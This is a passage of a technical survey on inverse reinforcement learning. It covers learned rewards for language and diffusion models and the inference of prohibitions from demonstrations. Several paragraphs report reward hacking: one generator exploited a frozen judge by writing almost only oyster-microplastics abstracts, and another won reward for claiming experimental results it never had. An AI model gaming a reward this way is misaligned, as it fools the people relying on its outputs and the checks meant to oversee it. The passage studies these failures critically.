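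A program can also sample from the constrained distribution $q$ without retraining the generator. In the arms example at $\alpha = 1$, it could keep every two-armed picture, 36.8% of the one-armed ones and 13.5% of the armless ones. The kept pictures would follow $q$ exactly, but the generator would have to draft about 2.6 pictures for each one kept. At $\alpha = 3$, it would have to draft about 4.6.

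An even simpler method, best-of-$N$ sampling, draws $N$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With three drafts, the chosen picture has 1.36 arms on average, against 1.39 for the best distribution with the same divergence from the base model. Yang and colleagues prove that the two become equivalent for long sequences, but they assume that the language model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Neither assumption holds for a real language model, so the proof only suggests why best-of-$N$ often competes well with reinforcement learning.

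## What have demonstration-learned rewards done for language and diffusion models?

RLHF learns its reward from people's comparisons of answers. Developers also have large collections of good answers without comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict those answers token by token, which is behaviour cloning. Several research groups have tried to infer a reward from the same answers, hoping that training on it would produce a better model than cloning does.

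### Fine-tuning already fits a reward

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that SFT maximises an IRL objective. They started from IQ-Learn, a 2021 method by Garg and colleagues that expresses the reward through the values $Q$ and $V$ of maximum causal entropy IRL. Appending a token to a text has only one possible result, so the reward of a token is its value minus the value of the text it leads to:

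$$r(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1}).$$

Maximum-entropy IRL gives a demonstrated answer of $H$ tokens a log-probability equal to its total reward minus $V(s_0)$, the logarithm of the prompt's partition function. Substituting for the reward gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

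The $V$ terms regroup this way because the value after the last token is zero. SFT maximises the right side, with the network's raw scores for each token as $Q$.

The proof assumes no discounting and no penalty on the reward itself. Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind had kept such a penalty when they fine-tuned language models in 2024. The penalty turns the objective into maximum likelihood plus a second term linking the values of successive tokens.

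The equivalence provides little information about the people who wrote the answers. A model trained on any text, even random text, fits some reward in this sense. It also fits many rewards at once, because adding a constant to every $Q$ at one point in the text changes the rewards but not the model's probabilities. The simplest choice is to set every $V$ to zero, which makes a token's reward its log-probability. If "is" has probability 0.8 and "blue" then has probability 0.5, their rewards are −0.22 and −0.69. Any other reward that fits differs from this one by $V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$ at each token. Over a whole answer, those differences add up to $V(s_0)$, which is the same for every answer to a prompt, so they don't affect which answer is best.

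Li and colleagues also offer a theorem that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. The theorem requires a penalty on the reward that curves upwards, whereas the equivalence requires no penalty. With the most common penalty of that kind, the squared size of the reward, the proof's conditions hold only if the correct reward is zero everywhere. The case for using the reward therefore depends on the experiments.

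### Training on the recovered reward

Using the log-probabilities as a reward has an obvious problem. If training maximises them together with entropy, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}] + H(\pi) = -D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}),$$

and the best policy is the fine-tuned model that training started from. Without the entropy term, the best policy always gives the most probable answer, which tends to be short. At an average probability of 0.5 per token, a 10-token answer scores −6.9 and a 100-token answer −69.

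Li and colleagues instead subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

A token gets a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable. Suppose the halfway model gives "blue" a probability of 0.4 and "grey" 0.6, and the finished model gives each 0.5. The rewards are 0.22 and −0.18. With a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the finished model, the best policy gives "blue" a probability of 0.6. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning was taking it.

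The team fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 prompts and answers from Open-Orca, a public collection whose answers come largely from other language models. They then ran reinforcement learning on the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of the fine-tuned model. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, where 50% would mean no improvement:

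| Model | Reward at every token | Same reward, paid at the end | No halfway checkpoint | Self-imitation (GSIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 49.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 46.6% | 56.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 44.5% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 50.6% | 60.3% |

The third column of results is the best evidence that the reward matters. The models in that column also trained on their own samples, but with raw log-probabilities as the reward, and they did no better than the fine-tuned model. Some of the difference may come from length, since raw log-probabilities favour short answers and AI judges often prefer long ones. GSIL, an earlier method, trains on the demonstrations together with the model's own answers and gets most of the same improvement. The new method beats it by 1 to 6 points.

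It is harder to tell whether the reward measures substance. Li and colleagues give one example, a question about overtime pay at 1.2 times the usual rate. When they changed the multiplier in a correct answer to 2.2, the reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the win rates measure only what GPT-4o prefers.

The halfway checkpoint worked best as the baseline. An earlier one made the rewards large and noisy, and a later one left too little difference to learn from. That fits the idea that the reward measures recent progress in fine-tuning. If so, a developer could roughly reproduce the effect without reinforcement learning by combining the two models' token probabilities when generating text.

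### Rewards for steps of reasoning

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but usually not the steps before it. A process reward model scores those steps, and training one normally requires either human labels for the steps or a search that tries many continuations from each step. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to learn a process reward model from expert solutions instead.

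Wu and colleagues apply guided cost learning to text, with the language model as the policy. When they train the reward model, they average the reward over the tokens of a solution to discourage the language model from exploiting it.

They took 7,000 problems each in mathematics and coding and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write four solutions to each. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, two small open models. The main comparison is with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same problem. Here its reward came from checking the final answer. These are average scores on five mathematics tests and two coding tests, in per cent:

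| Training | 3B, maths | 3B, coding | 4B, maths | 4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Cloning the expert | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Checked answers (RLOO) | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Cloning, then checked answers | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Cloning Claude's solutions made both models worse, so the learned reward was a better way to use the same demonstrations. But rePIRL's policy also received the checked-answer reward, and the learned reward had a weight of only 0.05 in the total for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one.

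The gain in mathematics is also less certain than the table suggests. For the smaller model, it is 2.8 points in the paper's text but 1.8 in its table. About 1.3 of those points come from two additional correct answers on the 30-problem AIME 2024 competition. When Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem instead of one, the advantage over checked answers alone was 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger.

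During training, rePIRL checks the policy's own solutions, adds the correct ones to the expert examples and uses only the failures as examples of what to avoid. In an ablation, Wu and colleagues left the policy's correct solutions out of the expert set. The smaller model's mathematics average fell from 33.5 to 31.7, the same as when it was trained with checked answers and no learned reward, so the demonstrations alone did not measurably improve that average.

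One likely explanation is that Claude and a small Qwen model write differently, so a reward model can tell their solutions apart by phrasing alone. Once correct solutions in Qwen's own style also count as good, phrasing no longer separates good solutions from bad ones. If that is right, the answer checker is a large part of why the reward depends on the mathematics rather than the style.

The finished reward contains information about correctness. When the smaller model trained on the process reward without the checked-answer reward, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 13.6 points from 46.0. Training on checked answers raised it by 17.6 points. In another test, the team froze a reward model and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on a different set of mathematics problems. The new policy did about as well as one trained on checked answers, although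 it needed an extra penalty for badly formatted output to limit reward hacking. This is a modest case of reuse, since the new policy started from the same base model as the reward and worked on the same kind of problem.

The frozen reward also helped select answers. When Qwen3-4B-Base generated several solutions to each AIME problem, choosing the one with the highest average reward beat taking the most common answer. Training the smaller model on mathematics with rePIRL took about 13.3 hours, compared with 9 hours using checked answers alone.

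### A judge trained on reference answers

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) removed the checker from training. Its method, reinforced adversarial learning, is close to generative adversarial imitation learning. A generator reasons about a question, then gives an answer. A second language model, the judge, receives only the question and the answer and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. That probability is the generator's reward. The two models train in turns, and the judge skips updates when it already distinguishes generated answers from reference answers too easily.

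The team first used three tasks with checkable answers and reserved the checker for evaluation. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target (Countdown), and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

| Task (generator size) | SFT on reference answers | Trained with the checker | Judge the generator's size | Largest judge reported |
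|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (0.6B) | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% (4B) |
| Countdown (1.7B) | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% (32B) |
| Molecular formula (8B) | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% (32B) |

The Countdown figures are average scores in which a well-formed wrong answer earns 0.2. On the first two tasks, the large judge's lead over the checker is within the margin of error, and the generators paired with judges were trained for longer. Matching a checker without using one during training is still a strong result.

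These experiments also separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra training more cleanly than the others do, because every generator trained on its own samples with the same settings and only the judge's size changed. A larger judge added 9 points in multiplication and 16 in Countdown, so the quality of the reward mattered.

For the molecules, the judge even beat the checker. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is because a checker gives every wrong answer the same score. Their training method compares answers to the same question, so with a checker, the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers are wrong. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, eight attempts all fail in 66% of cases. A judge can still score a formula that is wrong by one atom above one that is wrong by ten, and the judges' scores did correlate with the size of the error.

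The comparison with SFT needs more care because SFT trained the models to answer immediately, and they were evaluated with reasoning turned off. Four-digit multiplication is hard to do without intermediate steps. On the molecules, where reasoning seems to matter less, SFT beat every other method by a wide margin.

The judges learned only part of what they needed from the reference answers. Their instructions describe a reference as the exact product in multiplication, and list the rules for a valid solution in Countdown. In both tasks, the judge had to learn to check a standard that people had already written down, with help from whatever arithmetic it learned in pretraining. Only the molecule task left the standard unstated, although the question itself asks for the formula.

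### Abstracts that look real

Scientific abstracts leave much more room for style than numbers and formulas do. One experiment used 5,000 biomedical abstracts as references but instructed the generator only to write a plausible research abstract. With a judge that kept learning, nearly all the generated abstracts became biomedical, and they stayed about as varied as before training.

For comparison, a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to pick the real abstract from a pair and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The generator's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Haiku judged abstracts on this topic to be real, so the generator kept producing them. A judge that is still being trained can learn to recognise such an exploit, after which the generator is no longer rewarded for it.

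The most ambitious experiment used about 20,000 abstracts of grants from the US National Institutes of Health, and the generator had to write each abstract from only a title. Biomedical scientists compared real abstracts with generated ones and misidentified which was generated 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their error rate was 44% for the same generator before training, 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 27% for Claude Opus 5. The 55% has a margin of error of 9 points, so the improvement from training is uncertain for human readers. It is much clearer for a panel of five AI judges, whose error rate rose from at most 4% to 35%.

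Bou and colleagues report that the later abstracts are more coherently argued, with hypotheses that follow from preliminary findings and experiments that could rule out other explanations. But the generator had no preliminary findings, and one abstract still claims that a new drug has already outperformed a leading candidate in mice with kidney injuries. Real applicants describe such results because they have them, but the judge rewards the description whether or not an experiment took place. The reward captures more than surface style, since it favours a well-constructed argument, but it still measures resemblance to a good proposal, which a false claim can increase. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the generator and the judge.

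In these experiments, each judge trained only its own generator. If a generator matched the references perfectly, its judge would be no use for training another model, as in generative adversarial imitation learning. In multiplication, the judge's accuracy did approach chance as the generator improved.

### Preferences and checkers are more common

Language models usually get their reward from sources other than demonstrations. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which uses demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and derives the reward from preferences. For reasoning, Bou and colleagues say automatic checks have driven recent progress, citing DeepSeek's published accounts of its DeepSeekMath and R1 models.

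Preference data include worse answers, which demonstrations lack. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, someone asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite apology with a new deadline, and the preference data add a worse reply, saying that you were busy and professors have to deal with it. IRL is given only the polite reply, so it uses the model's own samples as the worse answers. This works while the model is poor. As the model improves, more of its samples are as good as the demonstrations, and the reward learns to penalize them for whatever differences remain. rePIRL avoids this problem by using a checker, but a developer who has a reliable checker can often use it directly as the reward.

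### An energy function for a faster image sampler

Learned rewards serve a different purpose in diffusion models. A standard diffusion model learns to remove noise in 1,000 or more small steps by imitating reversed recordings of pictures gradually turning into noise. Running the network 1,000 times is slow, so people use fewer, larger steps. The sampler then reaches noisy pictures unlike those in its training, and its errors compound as they do for the cloned taxi driver.

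Yoon, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models*, stopped imitating the individual steps and rewarded the sampler for where it ended up. Their reward comes from an energy-based model, which gives each picture a number $E(x)$ and a probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)/\tau}$. Low energy means high reward, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much entropy counts. With $p$ for the real pictures, $\pi$ for the sampler and $q$ for the energy-based model, training solves

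$$\min_q \max_\pi \; D(p \,\|\, q) - D(\pi \,\|\, q).$$

Both divergences contain the logarithm of the partition function, so it cancels. The remaining terms train the energy-based model to assign lower energy to real pictures and higher energy to generated ones, and train the sampler to produce low-energy pictures with high entropy.

The entropy of the finished pictures is hard to calculate, so Yoon and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the sampler's divergence instead:

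$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[E(x_T) + \tau \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi(x_{t+1} \mid x_t) + \tau \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\|x_{t+1} - x_t\|^2}{2 s_t^2}\Big].$$

Here $x_0$ is the initial noise, $x_T$ is the finished picture, and $s_t$ controls the penalty for large steps. Training penalizes the sampler for pictures with high energy and for steps that are too predictable or too long. A second network estimates the remaining penalty from each noisy picture, so the sampler can be improved one step at a time without tracing the effect of every parameter through the whole sequence.

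The paper illustrates the method on points in a plane that form eight clusters. The score is a distance between the generated and real points, so lower is better. An ordinary diffusion model scored 0.967 with 5 steps and 0.123 with 1,000. The new method scored 0.068 with 5 steps, and 0.076 when it started from an untrained sampler. The paper also reports high-quality images in 4 or 10 steps.

The results on the plane also show that a good sampler doesn't guarantee a good reward, because entropy mostly improved the energy rather than the samples. With the temperature at zero, the samples were nearly as good, at 0.074, but the energy was a much worse guide to where the data lay. Its score for telling real points from random ones fell from 0.898 to 0.707, where the best possible is about 0.906.

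If both models are flexible enough, the sampler and the energy-based model both match the real pictures by the end of training. The gain is speed, and the reward doesn't push the sampler to produce anything better than the data. Yoon and colleagues also use the energy to detect anomalies, but they don't use it to train a different generator.

### Denoising as the gradient of a reward

Robots also use diffusion models, to turn noise into an action such as a movement of the gripper. At each step the network estimates the score, which is the direction in which the log-probability of the action rises fastest. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, noticed that the score contains information about the demonstrator's values. In the maximum-entropy model, $\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = Q(s,a)/\alpha - \log Z(s)$, where $\alpha$ is a temperature and $Z(s)$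 is the partition function. Differentiating with respect to the action gives

$$\nabla_a \log \pi_E(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The partition function disappears because it doesn't depend on the action. A network that has learned to denoise has therefore learned the slope of $Q$, without an adversary or importance sampling. For example, if a driver's steering angles at a bend follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, the slope of the log-probability at angle $a$ is $-(a-10)/4$. Adding up this slope from 10 to 14 degrees gives $-2$, so the driver values 14 degrees $2\alpha$ less than 10 degrees.

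With two or more dimensions, this can fail. An ordinary diffusion network outputs an arrow for every action, and the arrows need not be the slopes of a single surface. They could point round in a circle, so that each action would be better than the one before it until the last led back to the first, which is impossible under any reward function. EnergyFlow, the method of Ji and colleagues, prevents this by having the network output a single number, the energy $E(s,a)$, and calculating the arrows as its negative gradient.

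Slopes give the differences between actions but not the overall level, so the energy determines $Q$ only up to an unknown constant for each state. SFT leaves the same freedom at each point in a text. The energy can be used to rank actions within a state, but it can't be used to compare states. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that these arbitrary constants can change the best policy in a task with several steps, so they subtract the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state.

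On five simulated manipulation tasks from RoboMimic, a standard benchmark, EnergyFlow succeeded in 93.8% of attempts on average, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary diffusion policy. On five tasks from Meta-World, another benchmark, it reached 92.5% against 90.7%. Its advantage grew as the starting positions moved further from those in the demonstrations. After 20 demonstrations, a real robot succeeded in every trial at putting a bottle in a box and opening a drawer. All these tests evaluated the policy's imitation rather than the reward, and they show that learning an energy doesn't harm the policy and may help it.

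Ji and colleagues trained policies from scratch by reinforcement learning on two of the RoboMimic tasks, using the centred energy as the reward. Both policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on a detailed reward written for the task. On Square, in which a robot fits a square nut onto a peg, the policy succeeded 95.3% of the time. Without the centring, progress stalled early.

The policy that imitated the demonstrations directly also scored 95.3% on Square. The recovered reward was good enough to teach the task again, which many learned rewards are not, but on this task it didn't make the robot better than its demonstrations. The best results came from adding a simple signal for completing the task, much as rePIRL's best results relied on checked answers. The new policies were also trained in the same simulated setting as the demonstrations. Since $Q$ includes the future consequences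 of an action in that setting, it would be wrong if the setting changed, as when the taxi driver's bridge closes, even if the demonstrator's underlying reward stayed the same.

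## Can prohibitions be inferred from demonstrations?

Suppose the taxi driver never crosses the old bridge, although it would save her five minutes on most trips to the hospital. Weights on minutes and tolls explain the rest of her driving but not why she avoids the bridge. Ordinary IRL would adjust the weights until they fitted, perhaps by penalizing bridges in general. A simpler explanation is that taxis aren't allowed on that bridge.

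Inverse constraint learning takes the reward as known and infers which prohibitions made the demonstrator pass up better-scoring behaviour. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) point out in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most tasks involve doing one thing while avoiding others, and that the thing to do is often easy to write down. For example, a designer can ask for the shortest travel time in one line, but would struggle to list everything a sensible driver won't do to save time.

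### Bans and penalties

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $b$ to the ordinary one. The best policy solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \le b,$$

where $J(\pi, r)$ is the policy's expected total reward and $J(\pi, c)$ its expected total cost. If crossing the bridge costs 1, a budget of 0.1 lets the driver cross on one trip in ten. A budget of zero makes the ban a hard constraint, and she may never cross.

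By contrast, a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty in the reward. Suppose each minute of travel adds −1 to the reward and crossing the bridge adds −10. A maximum-entropy driver crosses the bridge 0.7% of the time when it saves 5 minutes, but 99.3% of the time when roadworks on the other route raise the saving to 15 minutes. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) argues that an explicit set of unsafe states is more useful than a softened penalty in safety-critical settings.

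### Removing the forbidden trajectories

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy distribution and assume that every action has one certain outcome. For a set of prohibitions $C$, they remove every trajectory that violates it and rescale the rest:

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if } \tau \text{ obeys } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau \text{ obeys } C} e^{r(\tau)}.$$

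If $N$ independent demonstrations all obey $C$, their joint probability is

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{r(\tau_i)}.$$

The product doesn't depend on $C$, so only the partition function matters. Let $m(C)$ be the probability that the unconstrained model gives to all the trajectories that $C$ removes. Then $Z(C)$ is $1 - m(C)$ times the unconstrained partition function, and

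$$\frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid C)}{P(\mathcal{D} \mid \text{nothing forbidden})} = \left(\frac{1}{1 - m(C)}\right)^N.$$

The most likely set of prohibitions is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing a demonstration.

Suppose four equally rewarding routes lead to the hospital, and the driver uses only two of them in 20 trips. The probability of each trip's route is one quarter if nothing is forbidden and one half if the two unused routes are forbidden. The 20 trips are therefore $2^{20}$ (about a million) times more likely if those routes are forbidden.

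Demonstrations are much weaker evidence that a behaviour is prohibited if the driver would rarely have chosen it anyway. If the unconstrained model gives a route a probability of 1% on each trip, 20 trips that all avoid it are only 1.22 times as likely with a prohibition as without one.

A prohibition can cover a state, an action or a feature, such as any speed above 100 km/h. Because $n$ candidates form $2^n$ possible sets, the algorithm adds one prohibition at a time, choosing the one that most increases the likelihood of the demonstrations. It also forbids states that lead only to forbidden ones. For example, if a one-way street leads only to the forbidden bridge, the algorithm forbids the street too, because a driver who obeys the ban never enters it.

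The known reward can come from IRL. In a test with recordings of people walking, Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from walks through an empty space, then tried to detect a new obstacle from later walks.

Scobee and Sastry's method cannot infer a prohibition that any demonstration violates, so a single trip over the bridge keeps it from inferring the ban, even if a thousand other trips avoid the bridge. If most drivers respect a speed limit but a few break it, the method would infer a looser limit or none at all. Scobee and Sastry left this problem to future work.

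### Forbidden or merely unused?

The million-to-one ratio is so large mainly because the ban is compared with a weak alternative, in which the driver chooses afresh among all four routes every day. If she instead picked two favourites at random years ago and has split her trips evenly between them ever since, she could have picked any of six pairs, so the trips are only six times likelier under the ban than under the habit. Even that advantage exists only because we named the forbidden routes after seeing the trips. If a ban could equally well have fallen on any pair, the two explanations fit equally well, and more trips of the same kind won't help tell them apart.

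A small error in the known reward has a similar effect. If the designer left out speed bumps that lower the driver's reward by 5 points on each unused route, the driver's 20 trips are only 1.14 times as likely under a ban as under the speed bumps alone.

Forbidding another unused route always raises the likelihood, so after a single trip the explanation with the highest likelihood is that the other three routes are forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual remedy, a penalty on the number of prohibitions. If each prohibition subtracts 1 from the log-likelihood, one trip isn't enough to infer any. After 20 trips, forbidding both unused routes raises the log-likelihood by 13.9, which outweighs the penalty of 2. So with the penalty it takes more trips to conclude that unused routes are forbidden, but the conclusion can still be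 wrong, because a route may be unused without being forbidden.

### A classifier instead of a list

A robot arm has too many states to test one by one. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. A trajectory's score $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product over its steps, and the gradient has the familiar form:

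$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the maximum-entropy policy under the current constraint. Training alternates between finding that policy by constrained reinforcement learning and lowering $\zeta_\theta$ where the policy goes but the expert doesn't. An extra term pushes the network's outputs towards 1, so that it forbids as little as possible. The method saves time by using importance weights to reuse samples from older policies. It stops updating the network once the old and new policies have diverged too far.

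The result is no longer quite a hard constraint. The network never outputs exactly 1, so every action has some small cost, and a budget of zero would rule out every policy. Anwar and colleagues therefore set a very small positive budget, which lets a policy occasionally do something forbidden.

Multiplying over steps also makes the judgement strict. A trajectory of 100 steps, each with an output of 0.99, scores only 0.37. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object that this can make an agent very conservative and gives it no credit for recovering after a doubtful step. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, does not infer the constraint. It gives the agent the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty elsewhere, and is designed to keep the value of actions in unfamiliar states below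 that of the nearest demonstrated ones. An agent that strays therefore gains by returning to familiar states, but the algorithm still treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe.

### Is ordinary IRL enough?

Adriana Hugessen, Harley Wiltzer and Glen Berseth argued in 2024 that inferring certain classes of constraint from a single task reduces to ordinary IRL, which is simpler to implement. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*.

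Constrained reinforcement learning usually subtracts $\lambda c$ from the reward and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ until the policy stays within budget. If the learner may choose any non-negative cost, it can choose $\lambda c$ directly. It can then drop the multiplier and fit a single correction to the known reward, which is IRL with part of the reward fixed in advance. Similarly, in the speed bump example, a ban and a strong dislike predict almost the same trips, so the data barely distinguish them.

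A dislike and a ban can lead to different choices on a new task. If a route saves 15 minutes, the saving outweighs a dislike of 5 points, but a ban still applies. The best reason to learn prohibitions separately is therefore to reuse them on new tasks.

### One ban, many tasks

Learning from several tasks also helps distinguish forbidden behaviour from behaviour the expert just didn't use. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) write in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that constraint learning typically forbids everything the expert didn't do. They address this by using demonstrations of different tasks that share the same rules. A kitchen robot, for example, shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

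Suppose there are two routes the taxi driver never takes to the hospital, but she takes one of them to a school. That route is clearly permitted, so only the other might be prohibited. If she also avoids the other route on trips to the stadium and the market, where it would have been quicker, a habit formed on trips to the hospital doesn't explain her choices well.

Kim and colleagues treat the problem as a game. For each task $k$, the learner finds the policy $\pi_k$ that earns the most reward within the current constraint. It then picks the constraint that maximises

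$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^E, c)\big],$$

where $\pi_k^E$ is the expert's policy. This makes the learner's behaviour as costly as possible relative to the expert's, averaged over all the rounds so far. The two steps then repeat.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* had already looked for shared rules in a different way. It samples trajectories that obey every known rule and score better than the demonstrations. If the demonstrator was close to optimal, each of these trajectories must break an unknown rule, so an optimiser searches for an unsafe set that every sampled trajectory enters and no demonstration does. Both approaches need the rule to be the same in every task, so they would mislead a learner about a bus lane that taxis may use only with a passenger on board.

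### The point of no return

Even with perfect data, the learned prohibition can differ from the one the demonstrator had in mind. Suppose a driver means to forbid only crashing into a wall. Her car is heading straight for it at 20 metres per second, can't swerve, and can slow by at most 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. A safe driver is never 30 metres from the wall at that speed, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. Her demonstrations contain neither that state nor the crash, so the learner forbids both.

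Control engineers call the states where failure has already happened the failure set. The larger set of states from which failure is unavoidable, even with the best driving, is the backward reachable tube. Qadri and colleagues prove that ideal constraint learning recovers the tube. Their proof begins by showing that a driver who must avoid the failure set has exactly the same best policies as one who must avoid the tube, since any policy that enters the tube ends in failure. It then assumes an expert whose choices are random enough to reach every state outside the tube. The ideal classifier compares how often an unconstrained learner and the expert visit each state:

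$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

This is infinite exactly in the states the expert never visits, which make up the tube. Real experts don't visit every safe state, but if several demonstrators perform different tasks, they only need to cover the safe states together.

To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car steering around a circular obstacle in about 200 tasks with different starting points and goals. One version of the car could change its speed and direction roughly twice as sharply as the other. They calculated the true tubes with a numerical solver on a grid of 8 million points. The learned prohibitions resembled the tubes, and the less agile car had the larger prohibition. The team attributed the remaining errors to safe states that the demonstrations didn't cover.

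This causes trouble when a designer transfers the prohibition to another robot. A car with brakes twice as strong needs only 20 metres to stop from the same speed, but the first car's prohibition keeps it 40 metres away, which may leave it no permitted route in a cramped space. Transfer in the other direction can work well. If the original robot could stop instantly, its tube is the failure set itself, and a clumsier robot can use that set as long as it plans for its own stopping distance. Anwar and colleagues reported that their learned constraints transferred to robots with different bodies. The two findings may be compatible, because Qadri and colleagues note that earlier work commonly used agile systems.

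They compare learning a tube to learning a value function instead of a reward. The energy that EnergyFlow recovers has the same limitation. As a possible remedy, they suggest learning a constraint from each of several different robots and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid.

For the original robot, knowing the point of no return is an advantage. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use the learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then train a safety filter on the labels. The filter changes a controller's action as little as it can while keeping the system in the safe region. They compared it with a filter trained on the true labels:

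| Simulated system | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

Yang and Sibai call the two filters comparable, which is fair for the pendulum and the car but not for the quadrotor. A slower training procedure reduced the quadrotor's collisions to 9.3%. In the point-robot test, the learned constraint also forbade open space far from the obstacle, because the demonstrations stayed close to the obstacle.

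### Demonstrators who want different things

Recordings often come from many people, and a learner that assumes they all share one known reward may mistake a difference in taste for a rule. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer shared prohibitions and separate preferences together. Their method, MOCI, repeats these steps:

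1. It estimates the probability that each type of demonstrator produced each trajectory.
2. It refits each type's reward weights by maximum-entropy IRL, weighting the trajectories by those probabilities.
3. It forbids unvisited states one at a time until the gain in average log-likelihood falls below a threshold.

A threshold of 0.05 forbids a state only if roughly 5% or more of the trajectories the model expects would pass through it.

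The test used small grids of grass, rock, ordinary ground and forbidden water. Ten trajectories came from a simulated walker that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rock, with no labels showing which walker produced each. On a 5-by-5 grid, getting one cell wrong would give a mean squared error of 0.04. MOCI's error in identifying forbidden cells was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for the neural method of Anwar and colleagues.

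Most of this improvement doesn't seem to come from modelling two types of demonstrator. When Shah and colleagues allowed only one type, the error averaged 0.0267 over 50 sets of demonstrations, compared with 0.0233 for two types. That difference is much smaller than the variation between sets. It may matter more that MOCI learned the reward, while the rival methods took it as given. MOCI also marked as forbidden some ordinary cells that neither walker had any reason to visit. It needs the number of types in advance, and it can't learn rules that people sometimes break.

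### Learning without unsafe examples

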